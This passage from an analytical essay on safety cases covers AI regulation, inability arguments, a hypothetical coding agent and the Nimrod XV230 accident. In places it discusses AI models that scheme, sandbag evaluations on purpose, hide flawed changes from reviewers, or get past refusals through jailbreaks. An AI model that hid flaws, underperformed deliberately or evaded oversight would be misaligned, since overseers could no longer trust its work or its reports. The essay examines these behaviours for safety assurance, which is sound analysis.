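Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, also favours combining compliance with standards and a newly written argument. Software standards conflict, so compliance with any one of them can't settle whether software is safe, but someone who relies only on a new argument ignores the experience that standards contain. That seems right to me for brakes and reactors, where there is a lot of experience to draw on. The case for following established steps is weaker when the steps are only a few years old.

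### Process requirements for AI companies

AI companies' safety frameworks, which are only a few years old, typically say when a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety cases for the models of the time could build on the argument implicit in these frameworks, that a model isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. As with ISO 26262, somebody still has to write that argument down. A company can show that it ran every test in its framework, but it must also argue that the tests would reveal a dangerous model and that the thresholds for adding safeguards are set at the right level.

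Lawmakers have made some of these steps compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so compliance depends mainly on whether the company did what it said it would do. This gives the public something to check, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws.

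The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree not only to follow a series of steps, but also to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to explain why in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code therefore sets a requirement on the level of risk, although the companies define the criteria for acceptable risk. If a company takes the explanation seriously, it could be quite close to a safety case.

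In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they later agreed. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. A company could complete all these steps on time while running a dangerous model. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. They may also have little to audit against at first, because the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring them.

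The accord does ask auditors to assess results, specifically whether the controls work, but the value of their assessment will depend on what they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments or what independence requires. If an auditor agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, customers may take it as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is fair. ISO 26262 has the same problem, except that under the accord the company and its auditor can negotiate what to leave out.

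There is still a reasonable case for process requirements. Nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about what chance would be acceptable. But a regulator can check whether a company ran a test or reported an incident. If the law required a risk below some number, companies would probably produce calculations that the regulator could not verify.

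But following these steps is weak evidence of safety, because the inference depends on the same steps having worked before. AI companies published the first frameworks in 2023, and their models have changed a great deal since then. As Conlin and colleagues say of industrial sites, catastrophes are rare, so not having had one doesn't prove that the controls are sufficient. After three years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession, the 1/(n + 2) formula applied earlier to reactors, still puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 5. Few people would defend the rule's starting assumption for AI, but three years of experience would do little to correct it.

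### The coding agent's records

The software company can base a process argument for the coding agent on the procedures it already has for its human programmers. Someone other than the author must review each change, and reviewers must complete a training course. Staff must record which version of each tool they used and rehearse what to do if a release goes wrong. The company then collects records showing that everyone did these things.

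Some of these records would improve on the hazard log. To guard against misleading summaries from the agent, one row of the log relies on engineers reading the code for logins and payments. The review records might show that engineers typically approve 600 lines of such code in 40 seconds, which is too fast to read it properly. If version records show that the supplier updated the model in March, and all the test results date from January, the company can see that it has tested a different agent from the one it is using.

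The procedures protect less well against the slow loss of understanding that eventually stopped the payment system. The company never had a rule that engineers must keep up their knowledge of the code, because they used to do that by writing it. That knowledge can disappear even when every engineer has a training certificate and every change has an approval. The company could add a rule, but first somebody would have to notice that the old procedures depended on people writing the code.

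The rule about a separate reviewer similarly assumes that the reviewer and the author will make different mistakes. Two programmers tend to, so the rule works fairly well for people. Suppose the company now uses a second copy of the same AI model to review the agent's changes. The company can say that it has followed the rule, because the copy did not write the code. But the copy may miss many of the flaws that the agent missed.

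If 20 of the agent's next 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw, a reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 2 through, while a copy of the agent that catches 30% lets 14 through. In both cases, the company has records of 1,000 changes and 1,000 completed reviews. To tell the two apart, the company would have to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewer finds.

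## Arguing from the properties of the system

A property-based argument relies on claims about what a system does, can do or can't do. For example, counting the planted flaws a reviewer catches shows what the reviewer can do.

### Attributes, functions and components

An author can divide a claim about a system's behaviour in several ways, which are easy to compare using Bishop and colleagues' example of a nuclear control system. In this example, a single computer keeps some condition true in the plant. Suppose the condition is that the pressure in a vessel stays below a limit.

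Dividing by attribute means making separate claims about aspects of the computer's behaviour, such as whether it responds in time, calculates accurately and copes with bad input. Dividing by function means arguing that the computer does each of its jobs correctly. It reads measurements, works out a response and sends commands to the plant, in a fixed cycle that it repeats. Dividing by component means making separate claims about the operating system, which moves data in and out, and the application program, which does the calculations.

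The choice affects which faults are easy to see. Suppose the application calculates the right answer but takes too long, so the command reaches the valve too late. Dividing the claim by attribute gives the author a branch for timeliness, where they will probably consider this fault. They may miss it if they divide the claim by component, because the application calculated correctly and the operating system waited for the result, as it should. Bishop and colleagues note that the application can influence the operating system only through the time it takes, but they leave timing out to keep the example simple.

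### The specification and the software

Bishop and colleagues place two claims under their top claim: that the specification is adequate and that the software implements it. They develop only the implementation claim in detail. It has eight parts, including a claim that the code the computer runs matches the code the engineers analysed.

Proof and testing mostly support the implementation claim, because both compare the software with its specification. Suppose the specification requires the computer to open a relief valve when the measured pressure exceeds 150 bar. A tester can feed in a reading of 151 bar and see whether the valve opens. A mathematical proof can establish that the software opens the valve for every reading above 150 bar.

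Showing that the specification is adequate takes more. Call the behaviour it requires S, the engineers' assumptions about the plant E, and the condition C. The specification is adequate if

S and E together imply C, and E is true.

Engineers can check the implication with a model of the plant, as Bishop and colleagues suggest, but the model contains the same assumptions. Suppose the pipe to the pressure sensor gets blocked. The reading stays at 140 bar while the real pressure climbs, and the software keeps the valve closed, as specified. The vessel can burst even though the software passed every test and the proof contains no mistake.

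Guaranteeing the condition may not be enough for safety either. If the valve opens on time but sprays steam over a maintenance worker, the worker is hurt even though the pressure stays below its limit. Bishop and colleagues therefore add a hazard-based part to the argument.

Bishop and colleagues report that defects in specifications are a significant cause of failure even in highly reliable computer systems. Developers who carefully follow a flawed specification will reproduce its errors, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

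Even a proof about the code can depend on assumptions that nobody has justified. In *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, Basir (2010) developed a way to turn such proofs into safety cases, partly so that readers could see those assumptions. Basir tried the method on spacecraft navigation software. One of the properties to be proved was that a program gives every variable a value before using it. This is worth proving, but software with this property can still calculate the wrong direction for the spacecraft.

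### Interactions between the parts

A system may be unsafe even if every part has the properties its designers want. Kelly writes in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that safety is not a "sum of parts" property. One of Kelly's diagrams shows an argument that a system is safe because functions A, B and C are each safe. This argument works only if the functions are also independent, a claim the diagram leaves to a separate argument.

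That claim can stop being true when a design changes, as in aircraft. Each electronic system traditionally had its own computers, and this physical separation made it reasonable to analyse each system alone. Aircraft makers then began moving several functions onto a shared computer, where a failure in one program can spread to another through shared memory or communication lines. An engineer could copy the old arguments for navigation and engine control almost word for word, and each might still look convincing, but the physical separation that justified analysing them separately would be gone.

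Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty functions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Kelly suggests writing a separate argument about the shared equipment, showing, for example, that no program can interfere with another's memory. If that argument is sound, engineers can rule out many interactions without listing them.

Gaps can also appear when different teams write different branches of the argument, because, as Kelly warns, each team may assume that another is dealing with a problem. An author can discuss interactions in every branch or in a separate one. A separate branch seems safer, because somebody is then responsible for it and a reviewer can see if it is empty.

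### Arguing that a system is unable to cause harm

In AI, the most common property-based argument has been about something the system can't do. An inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Severe harm requires capability K.
2. The system lacks capability K.
3. Therefore, the system cannot cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, so any mistake must be in a premise. Developers put most of their effort into testing whether the system lacks K. But the premise that severe harm requires K is a claim about every possible route to severe harm:

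For every route r to severe harm, r requires K.

A single route that doesn't require K makes this premise false, so asserting it is the same kind of claim as saying that a hazard log is complete. But a hazard log gives reviewers a list to compare with their own ideas, whereas the premise fits in one sentence and may come with no list. In terms of the inequality from the start, showing that the system lacks K removes the routes that need K and leaves the remainder as large as before.

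The author also chooses K, and making one premise easier to defend tends to make the other harder. If K is a modest ability, such as writing working code, the claim that severe harm requires it is more plausible, but any useful model will have it. If K is the ability to outwit the world's best security experts, it is easier to show that the model lacks it, but the model could do severe damage in many ways without it.

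Requiring two capabilities at once has a similar effect. If severe harm needs both K₁ and K₂, the author only has to show that the system lacks one of them. But any route to severe harm that needs only one of them is a counterexample to that requirement.

Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming has this form, with stealth and situational awareness as the two capabilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when faulty code it had released sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

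Neither accident involved deception. Knight Capital's loss is below the review's $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the review puts the loss from CrowdStrike's accident at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm rather than accidents, but if a mistake can do this much damage through one accepted change, a deliberate attacker might not need much stealth either.

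*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes inability as one of four types of argument and compares them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but doesn't. In a deference argument, a credible head of security vouches that the diamond is safe, as a trusted AI adviser might vouch for another AI system. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these types in order as AI became more powerful. Arguments that rest on oversight also depend on a completeness claim, because whoever makes them must show that the overseers could stop every harmful strategy open to the AI, including those nobody has thought of.

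*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* puts a model's inability to do harm and its refusal to do harm in the same category, "intrinsic" arguments. The difference matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be fully capable of helping, and somebody who tricks or retrains it may get that help.

### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows in detail how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The argument goes from a general risk to a test score in several steps.

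Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which don't. These two categories cover all attacks by definition. The "novel" category is rather like Kaplan and Garrick's "other", but has no probability attached. Since nobody can test a model on an unknown type of attack, the developer promises to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if any appear and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might arrive faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the model. Withdrawing it may be impossible if the developer has released it for download.

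For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security and has a budget of up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spare. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

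Under the template, developers should evaluate at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This is sensible if AI models gain abilities in order of difficulty, but they often do some difficult things well and some easy things badly. A model might write unconvincing scam emails and still be very good at finding flaws in a million lines of code.

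The developer can't ask people to attack a real water company, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to predict performance in a real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. To decide which score would be worrying, the developer also needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges without the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

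Finally, the developer runs the evaluations. It can let the model work alone, have someone guide it, or compare how well people do with and without its help. A low score might mean that the evaluators used poor prompts or gave the model too few tools, or that the model did badly on purpose (sandbagging). To reduce both doubts, evaluators can train the model on examples of successful solutions and see if its score rises. A score that stays low isn't conclusive, because a government with a private collection of software flaws might have better examples to train it on.

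To their credit, Goemans and colleagues explicitly claim at each division in their template that the breakdown is complete enough. They propose evidence for some of these claims, such as outside experts' approval of the choice of risk models. They leave others as assumptions, including the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

Goemans and colleagues say they don't try to establish with their template that the AI system is safe overall, or that cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control are the only major risk areas. The template measures whether a model makes people more skilled. They leave attacks by an AI acting alone to later research, which they say should also consider whether AI could make attacks larger or more frequent. An expert who used a model to run fifty attacks at once instead of one would be no more skilled than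 before. So the premise that severe harm requires a rise in skill is false if it covers all cyber harm, although a risk model for this expert could be added to the template.

### What 2026 models can do

The most capable models no longer fit the other premise either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. It had no human help, and its fastest run cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The template's non-expert had a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks.

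Thesis9 lists some important limits of the test. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because of the missing defenders and the head start, the test may overstate what the model could do to a real company. But an inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, so turning them off was the right way to test it.

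Other results support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A developer might still try to argue that a model like this can't break into the best-defended systems, but that is a much narrower claim than saying it can't help a beginner.

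OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it now relies on safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, so the company also needs monitoring.

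Clymer and colleagues had rated tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence, but evidence that would not scale to very powerful systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) had also predicted that future systems would probably exceed the thresholds that inability arguments rely on. The template can still work for weaker models, but developers can no longer use it to argue that cyber risk from the leading models is low.

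### Properties that cover unnamed hazards

The best reason to argue from properties is that some of them rule out hazards nobody has named. The operating system in the nuclear example runs in cycles of fixed length and does the same things in the same order each time, whatever values it reads from the plant. If it responded to each signal as it arrived, engineers would have to work out which emergencies might send more signals at once than the computer could handle. With the fixed cycle, they don't have to, because many signals arriving at once can't overload the operating system in this way.

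This works because the property limits everything the operating system does, and engineers can confirm it by examining the design. A test score gives weaker support, because it covers only the tasks that somebody chose. But a score far enough below the level of concern can make up for much of this weakness. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that often struggled to stay on topic for a page. GPT-2 does badly at almost everything a catastrophe might require, so it is reasonable to think it won't cause one, even by a route nobody has considered. Few people would make the same argument about a model that can do a programmer's job.

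### The coding agent's properties

The software company may not be able to rely on the supplier's safety argument for the agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a fictional robotics company that wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 could rely on DeepMind's inability argument. The company couldn't, partly because DeepMind had made its claim about use inside Google, under oversight that customers don't get when they buy the model.

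The two companies also cared about different amounts of harm. Barrett and colleagues took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An agent could cause $50 million of damage, five times the robotics company's limit, without contradicting DeepMind's claim.

So the software company writes its own inability argument. It claims that the agent could cause serious harm only by hiding a harmful change from the reviewers, and that the agent can't do this. As evidence, the company instructs the agent to hide flaws in 200 changes, and the reviewers catch all 200. This is encouraging, but if the agent could get 15 in every 1,000 flawed changes past the reviewers, there would still be about a 5% chance of them catching all 200. The agent also might not have tried its hardest.

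Better tests could reduce these doubts, but they wouldn't help with routes to harm that don't involve hiding anything. If the security scanner goes offline and the system merges changes unchecked, a harmful change can get through without the agent deceiving anyone. The agent might also make an honest mistake that looks correct to everyone, as programmers do.

The slow loss of understanding can happen even if the agent hides nothing and makes no mistakes, so proving that every change met its specification wouldn't rule it out.

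Limiting the agent's access would give the company a more useful property. If the agent's machine has no connection to the customer database and no password for it, the agent can't delete the database directly. The company can argue this without listing everything that might lead the agent to try, such as a bug, a malicious instruction in a file it read, or an aim of its own. However, the code the agent writes will run on servers that can access the database, so the company needs a separate argument about that code.

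The company could also claim that its own engineers can restore payments within four hours without the agent's help. To test this, it could break a copy of the payment system every three months and time the repair. If the repair takes 50 minutes in the first year and nine hours in the second, the company knows the claim has become false, even if nobody has worked out why. The test would reveal the engineers' loss of understanding without anyone having named it as a hazard. But the company would only think to make this claim if it counted its engineers as part of the system.

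## The Nimrod safety case and what it shows

Most of the examples so far have been hypothetical or written to illustrate a method, but the Nimrod MR2 was a real aircraft with a full safety case. The Royal Air Force (RAF) used it for reconnaissance, at first mainly over the sea and later over Afghanistan and Iraq. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

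The fire that destroyed XV230 was listed as hazard H73, which concerned a hot-air duct and had a final rating of "Tolerable". This example therefore helps show what the structure of an argument can and can't do once someone has recorded a hazard.

### The fire

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together, about 90 seconds after the aircraft had taken on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in mid-air. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the warnings the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode. Fighting in the area kept investigators away from the crash site, so they relied on witnesses, photographs and the recovered flight recorder.

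Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct lit the fire. It ran through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank, and was hot enough to ignite fuel that touched it. The source of the fuel is less certain. The original investigators thought it had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked from a coupling between two fuel pipes. After seeing new evidence, Haddon-Cave judged the overflow more likely.

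The overflow could have happened without anything breaking, while the duct and a valve just ahead of the bay both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that the valve could release surplus fuel during refuelling, and that the fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and get in again through joints and seals.

The aircraft's makers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969 and, ten years later, added a cooling system that used its hot air during flight. In about 1989 they installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. Each change might have looked reasonable to an engineer who considered it separately from the others.

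### Who wrote the safety case

A new regulation required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002, but work on the Nimrod's had already begun. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, says the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, listing hazards and assessing many of them. In the third phase, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group responsible for supporting the aircraft, had to settle the hazards that BAE Systems had left unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

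In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. This is an important simplification of the account in the Review, because the Ministry's own team gave H73 its rating.

### What happened to H73

The Nimrod safety case contained several factual errors about the bay and its surroundings. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists them in its manual.

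| Subject | What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | The bay had a system to detect and suppress fires | It had neither |
| Use of the duct | Hot air flowed through it only while the engines were starting | Hot air routinely flowed through it during flight |
| Insulation | The duct's surface was cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
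| Fuel leaks | A coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Errors like these multiply, so two simple mistakes about the aircraft can make an urgent hazard look negligible. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks fuel will leak into the bay once in 100,000 flying hours, the duct is hot for 2% of each flight, and the suppression system puts out nine fires in ten. The estimated rate of uncontrolled fires is then one in 50 million hours. If the duct is actually hot for the whole flight and there is no suppression system, the rate is one in 100,000 hours, 500 times higher.

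The estimated leak rate was wrong too. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, one leak per million hours would mean one leak a century. The 30 leaks in 1988 could have been anywhere in the fuel system, but even if only one in a hundred was next to the duct, the rate there would still have been 30 times the estimate.

When BAE Systems finished its work, about 40% of the hazards were "Open" (unresolved) and about 30% were "Unclassified" (without a risk rating). Hazard H73 was both. Some of the open entries contained little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

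In 2004, BAE Systems held meetings to hand over the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified, and left its customer with the impression that the task was complete. The reports were available, but the project team failed to read them carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives supported the sign-off without having read any of them.

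The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought the grade should have been higher, which would have required further action. The BBC's report, *Nimrod downed by 'design flaw'*, places the grading at a meeting in August 2004, but Haddon-Cave places it after the handover.

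This last step hid the risk. The entry for H73 already contained false information about the bay, but its status, "Unclassified", was accurate because nobody had established how dangerous the fire was. Readers could see from that status that there was work to do, but they had no reason to look further once the team changed it to "Tolerable".

The list was also less complete than the presence of H73 suggests. It included the danger from the duct, but not the possibility that fuel could reach the duct by overflowing during refuelling. How much this omission mattered would have depended on the remedy. Stopping hot air from flowing through the duct in flight would have removed the danger from both leaks and overflows. If engineers had only replaced the couplings, an overflow could still have started the fire.

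### Structure, belief and organisation

The structure of the argument doesn't explain why H73, the duct fire hazard, got the wrong rating. Because the argument was divided by hazard, H73 had its own entry, with a status that showed the work was unfinished. A reviewer with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the open entries in an afternoon.

A stricter structure might still have helped. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that every step must follow from the claims beneath it, a single open hazard leaves the top claim unproved. Nobody enforced such a rule for the Nimrod, so its safety case could be handed over with four in ten hazards open. Kelly's *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) describes a similar problem, in which a safety case claims that "all identified hazards" have acceptable controls and only refers the reader to the hazard log, so the diagram looks complete whatever the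 log contains.

The length of the list may have made matters worse. Hill (2019), in slides for nuclear safety specialists, includes the case's 1,300 "hazards" among its problems. A reviewer with 100 hours would have less than five minutes for each. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases commonly gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Structure seems more relevant to the missing overflow. As with the Mars Polar Lander, an analyst listing component failures could easily have missed it. Zonal analysis of the area around the bay could have found it, though Jones and Wilson note that many aircraft entered service before that technique was established. However, earlier refuelling had already shown that the valve could release fuel and that the fuel could get back into the aircraft. The analysts could have learned this by reviewing past incidents.

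Haddon-Cave put more weight on the belief, which everyone involved seems to have shared, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but it isn't enough to show that a fire is as rare as the authors supposed. The danger from refuelling dated only from about 1989. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, it flew about 150,000 hours between then and 2004. A hazard that destroyed one aircraft every 150,000 hours on average would have had about a 37% chance of destroying none in that time. That rate is almost seven times one in a million hours, yet the absence of a disaster was only weak evidence against it. If crews refuelled in the air more often as operations in Afghanistan and Iraq grew, the earlier years would be even weaker evidence about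 the risk in 2006.

In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, the same part of the hot air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning. Each fuel leak was also evidence against the leak rate in the safety case, but leaks had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone.

The third explanation is organisational. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes the Ministry of Defence during the period when the team was supposed to be checking the safety case. The branch that supported aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years and was reorganised repeatedly. Meanwhile, the Ministry abolished the post of RAF Chief Engineer and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. A team that reviewed the Nimrod in 1998 had warned that fewer people were trying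 to keep up the same level of activity with fewer serviceable aircraft, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment".

A relatively junior member of the project team managed the safety case without adequate supervision. The engineers and aircrew who worked with the Nimrod at its base, RAF Kinloss, took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Auditors could have noticed this, but Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check how they were produced rather than their contents.

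Haddon-Cave thought that the cuts partly explained the failures of the project team's leaders but didn't excuse them. This seems fair, because some of the necessary checks would have taken almost no time or money. An engineer at Kinloss could have said that the duct was in use during flight, and a walk round the aircraft would have shown that the bay had no fire suppression. Money and time pressure can explain why the team didn't commission a large new study, but the belief that the aircraft was safe better explains why nobody asked these simple questions.

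Haddon-Cave, however, knew which hazard had killed people and worked backwards from it, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The Review also does not compare the Nimrod safety case with equally poor ones for aircraft that never crashed. If such cases were common, as Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms suggest, a bad safety case may be little help in predicting which aircraft will catch fire.

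### Would another structure have done better?

A process-based case would probably have hidden the problem at least as well. It could have truthfully recorded that BAE Systems delivered a list of hazards, that the parties held handover meetings and that an independent adviser agreed to the sign-off. A demanding auditor might have discovered that the project team had not followed its own safety management plan, or had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. But the auditor would have needed the curiosity that the reviewers of H73 lacked.

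Rules about the design would have been more useful than rules about the paperwork. Baber told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". If the team had checked the aircraft against a rule that forbade this arrangement, it would have found the danger without estimating how often the couplings leaked.

A property-based case could have contained a similar claim, that fuel cannot reach any exposed surface hot enough to ignite it. This claim covers leaks, overflows and any other source of fuel, including those nobody has thought of. An inspector could have disproved it by measuring the surface temperatures.

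But the authors might have claimed that no surface was hot enough to start a fire and still been wrong. They had written that insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside, and they could have used that sentence as evidence. A better claim would have made the truth easier to check, but someone would still have had to look at the duct.

### Whether arguing for safety causes bias

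Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, made a more basic objection, that arguing for safety encourages confirmation bias. Leveson thinks analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. On this view, a prescribed process of hazard analysis avoids the bias because the analysts are looking for dangers and have no favourable conclusion to defend.

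The Nimrod errors may support this less than they appear to. All four in the table made the aircraft seem safer than it was, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if mistakes were equally likely to go either way. But investigators looking for the cause of a fire naturally concentrate on mistakes that concealed it. The safety case may also have exaggerated some dangers, and those errors would have attracted much less attention.

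The objection also describes people who search selectively for evidence, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case hardly seem to have searched. They didn't have to explain away the fact that the duct was hot in flight, because nobody had asked about it. The invented fire suppression system fits the objection better, because an author who wants to close an entry has a reason to accept a control on paper and little reason to check that it exists.

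The idea that a prescribed process escapes the bias is harder to defend. The first two phases of the Nimrod safety case were largely a hazard analysis, so the people working on it were supposed to be looking for dangers. But they believed the aircraft was safe, which affected how hard they looked.

The London Review of Books piece describes a similar failure in food safety. Food businesses use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, which requires them to identify what could contaminate the food and where to prevent it. A butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning had a plan of this kind. The plan falsely stated that the butcher had won hygiene awards, and it gave a cooling speed that was physically impossible. It left out the handling of bought-in products, where the errors that caused the outbreak occurred. Inspectors noticed none of this. The butcher was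 supposed to look for hazards but wanted to pass the inspection, just as a manufacturer wants its aircraft approved.

Defenders of safety cases can also point out that someone other than the author is supposed to challenge the argument. The Military Aviation Authority compares the author to a lawyer addressing a jury, except that nobody should presume the system safe. A biased author does less harm when facing a competent opponent. On the Nimrod, the project team and QinetiQ were both supposed to question BAE Systems' work, and neither did. Leveson could fairly reply that a method that depends so heavily on a competent opponent is risky where such opponents are scarce, as they probably are for new technologies.

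There is little evidence to settle the matter. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite Leveson's paper among studies suggesting that regulators lack evidence that safety cases are effective for oversight. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who come from the tradition that developed safety cases, treat the method's value as a question for research in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) and propose ways to make progress on it. That is a better reply than claiming that the method is already proven. However, a lack of evidence for safety cases is not evidence that prescribed processes work better. Experiments on how people search for dangers can test the bias more directly than a single accident can.

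The most reasonable conclusion from the Nimrod is that Leveson was right that somebody has to try seriously to show that the system is unsafe, but was too hopeful about the process. A company can ask for this work in addition to a safety case, for example by commissioning a counter-case, and the people doing it need to gain something from finding a problem.

### The same objection for AI

Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, raised a related concern in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. If the public expects an AI company to publish a case that its models are safe, the company's staff have a conclusion to defend, which may distort what they tell the public and what they believe themselves. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the evidence about how dangerous their systems are and describe the biggest problems with their precautions.

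The difference between a risk report and a safety case is clearest when the risk is unacceptably high. Suppose a company's researchers think there is a 5% chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. They can state that in a risk report, but they can't write an honest safety case, because its conclusion that the model is safe would be false. They must either decline to write one or find a way to lower the estimate. If the company intends to release the model anyway, they will be under strong pressure to lower it.

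H73 illustrates the concern. Its "Unclassified" status was accurate but embarrassing. The project team needed an acceptable rating for every hazard before it could call the work finished, and it chose "Tolerable" for H73. It would have had less reason to choose that rating if its task had been to report the risk from the duct as accurately as possible.

A risk report doesn't automatically require a company to act. The company can publish a risk estimate of 5%, list its problems candidly and carry on. A safety case at least sets a standard that the company can fail to meet, although this is only useful if failing has consequences. A company that writes a risk report instead also still has an incentive to look good. It chooses which evidence to collect, and its staff know that a high estimate will cause trouble.

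For AI companies, the choice between a safety case and a risk report may matter less than whether anyone can stop a release. A regulator with that power needs a clear claim to accept or reject, and it should expect the company to argue for approval. If nobody has that power, a safety case is mostly a public statement that everything is fine, and a risk report would be more informative.

### The "Risk Case"

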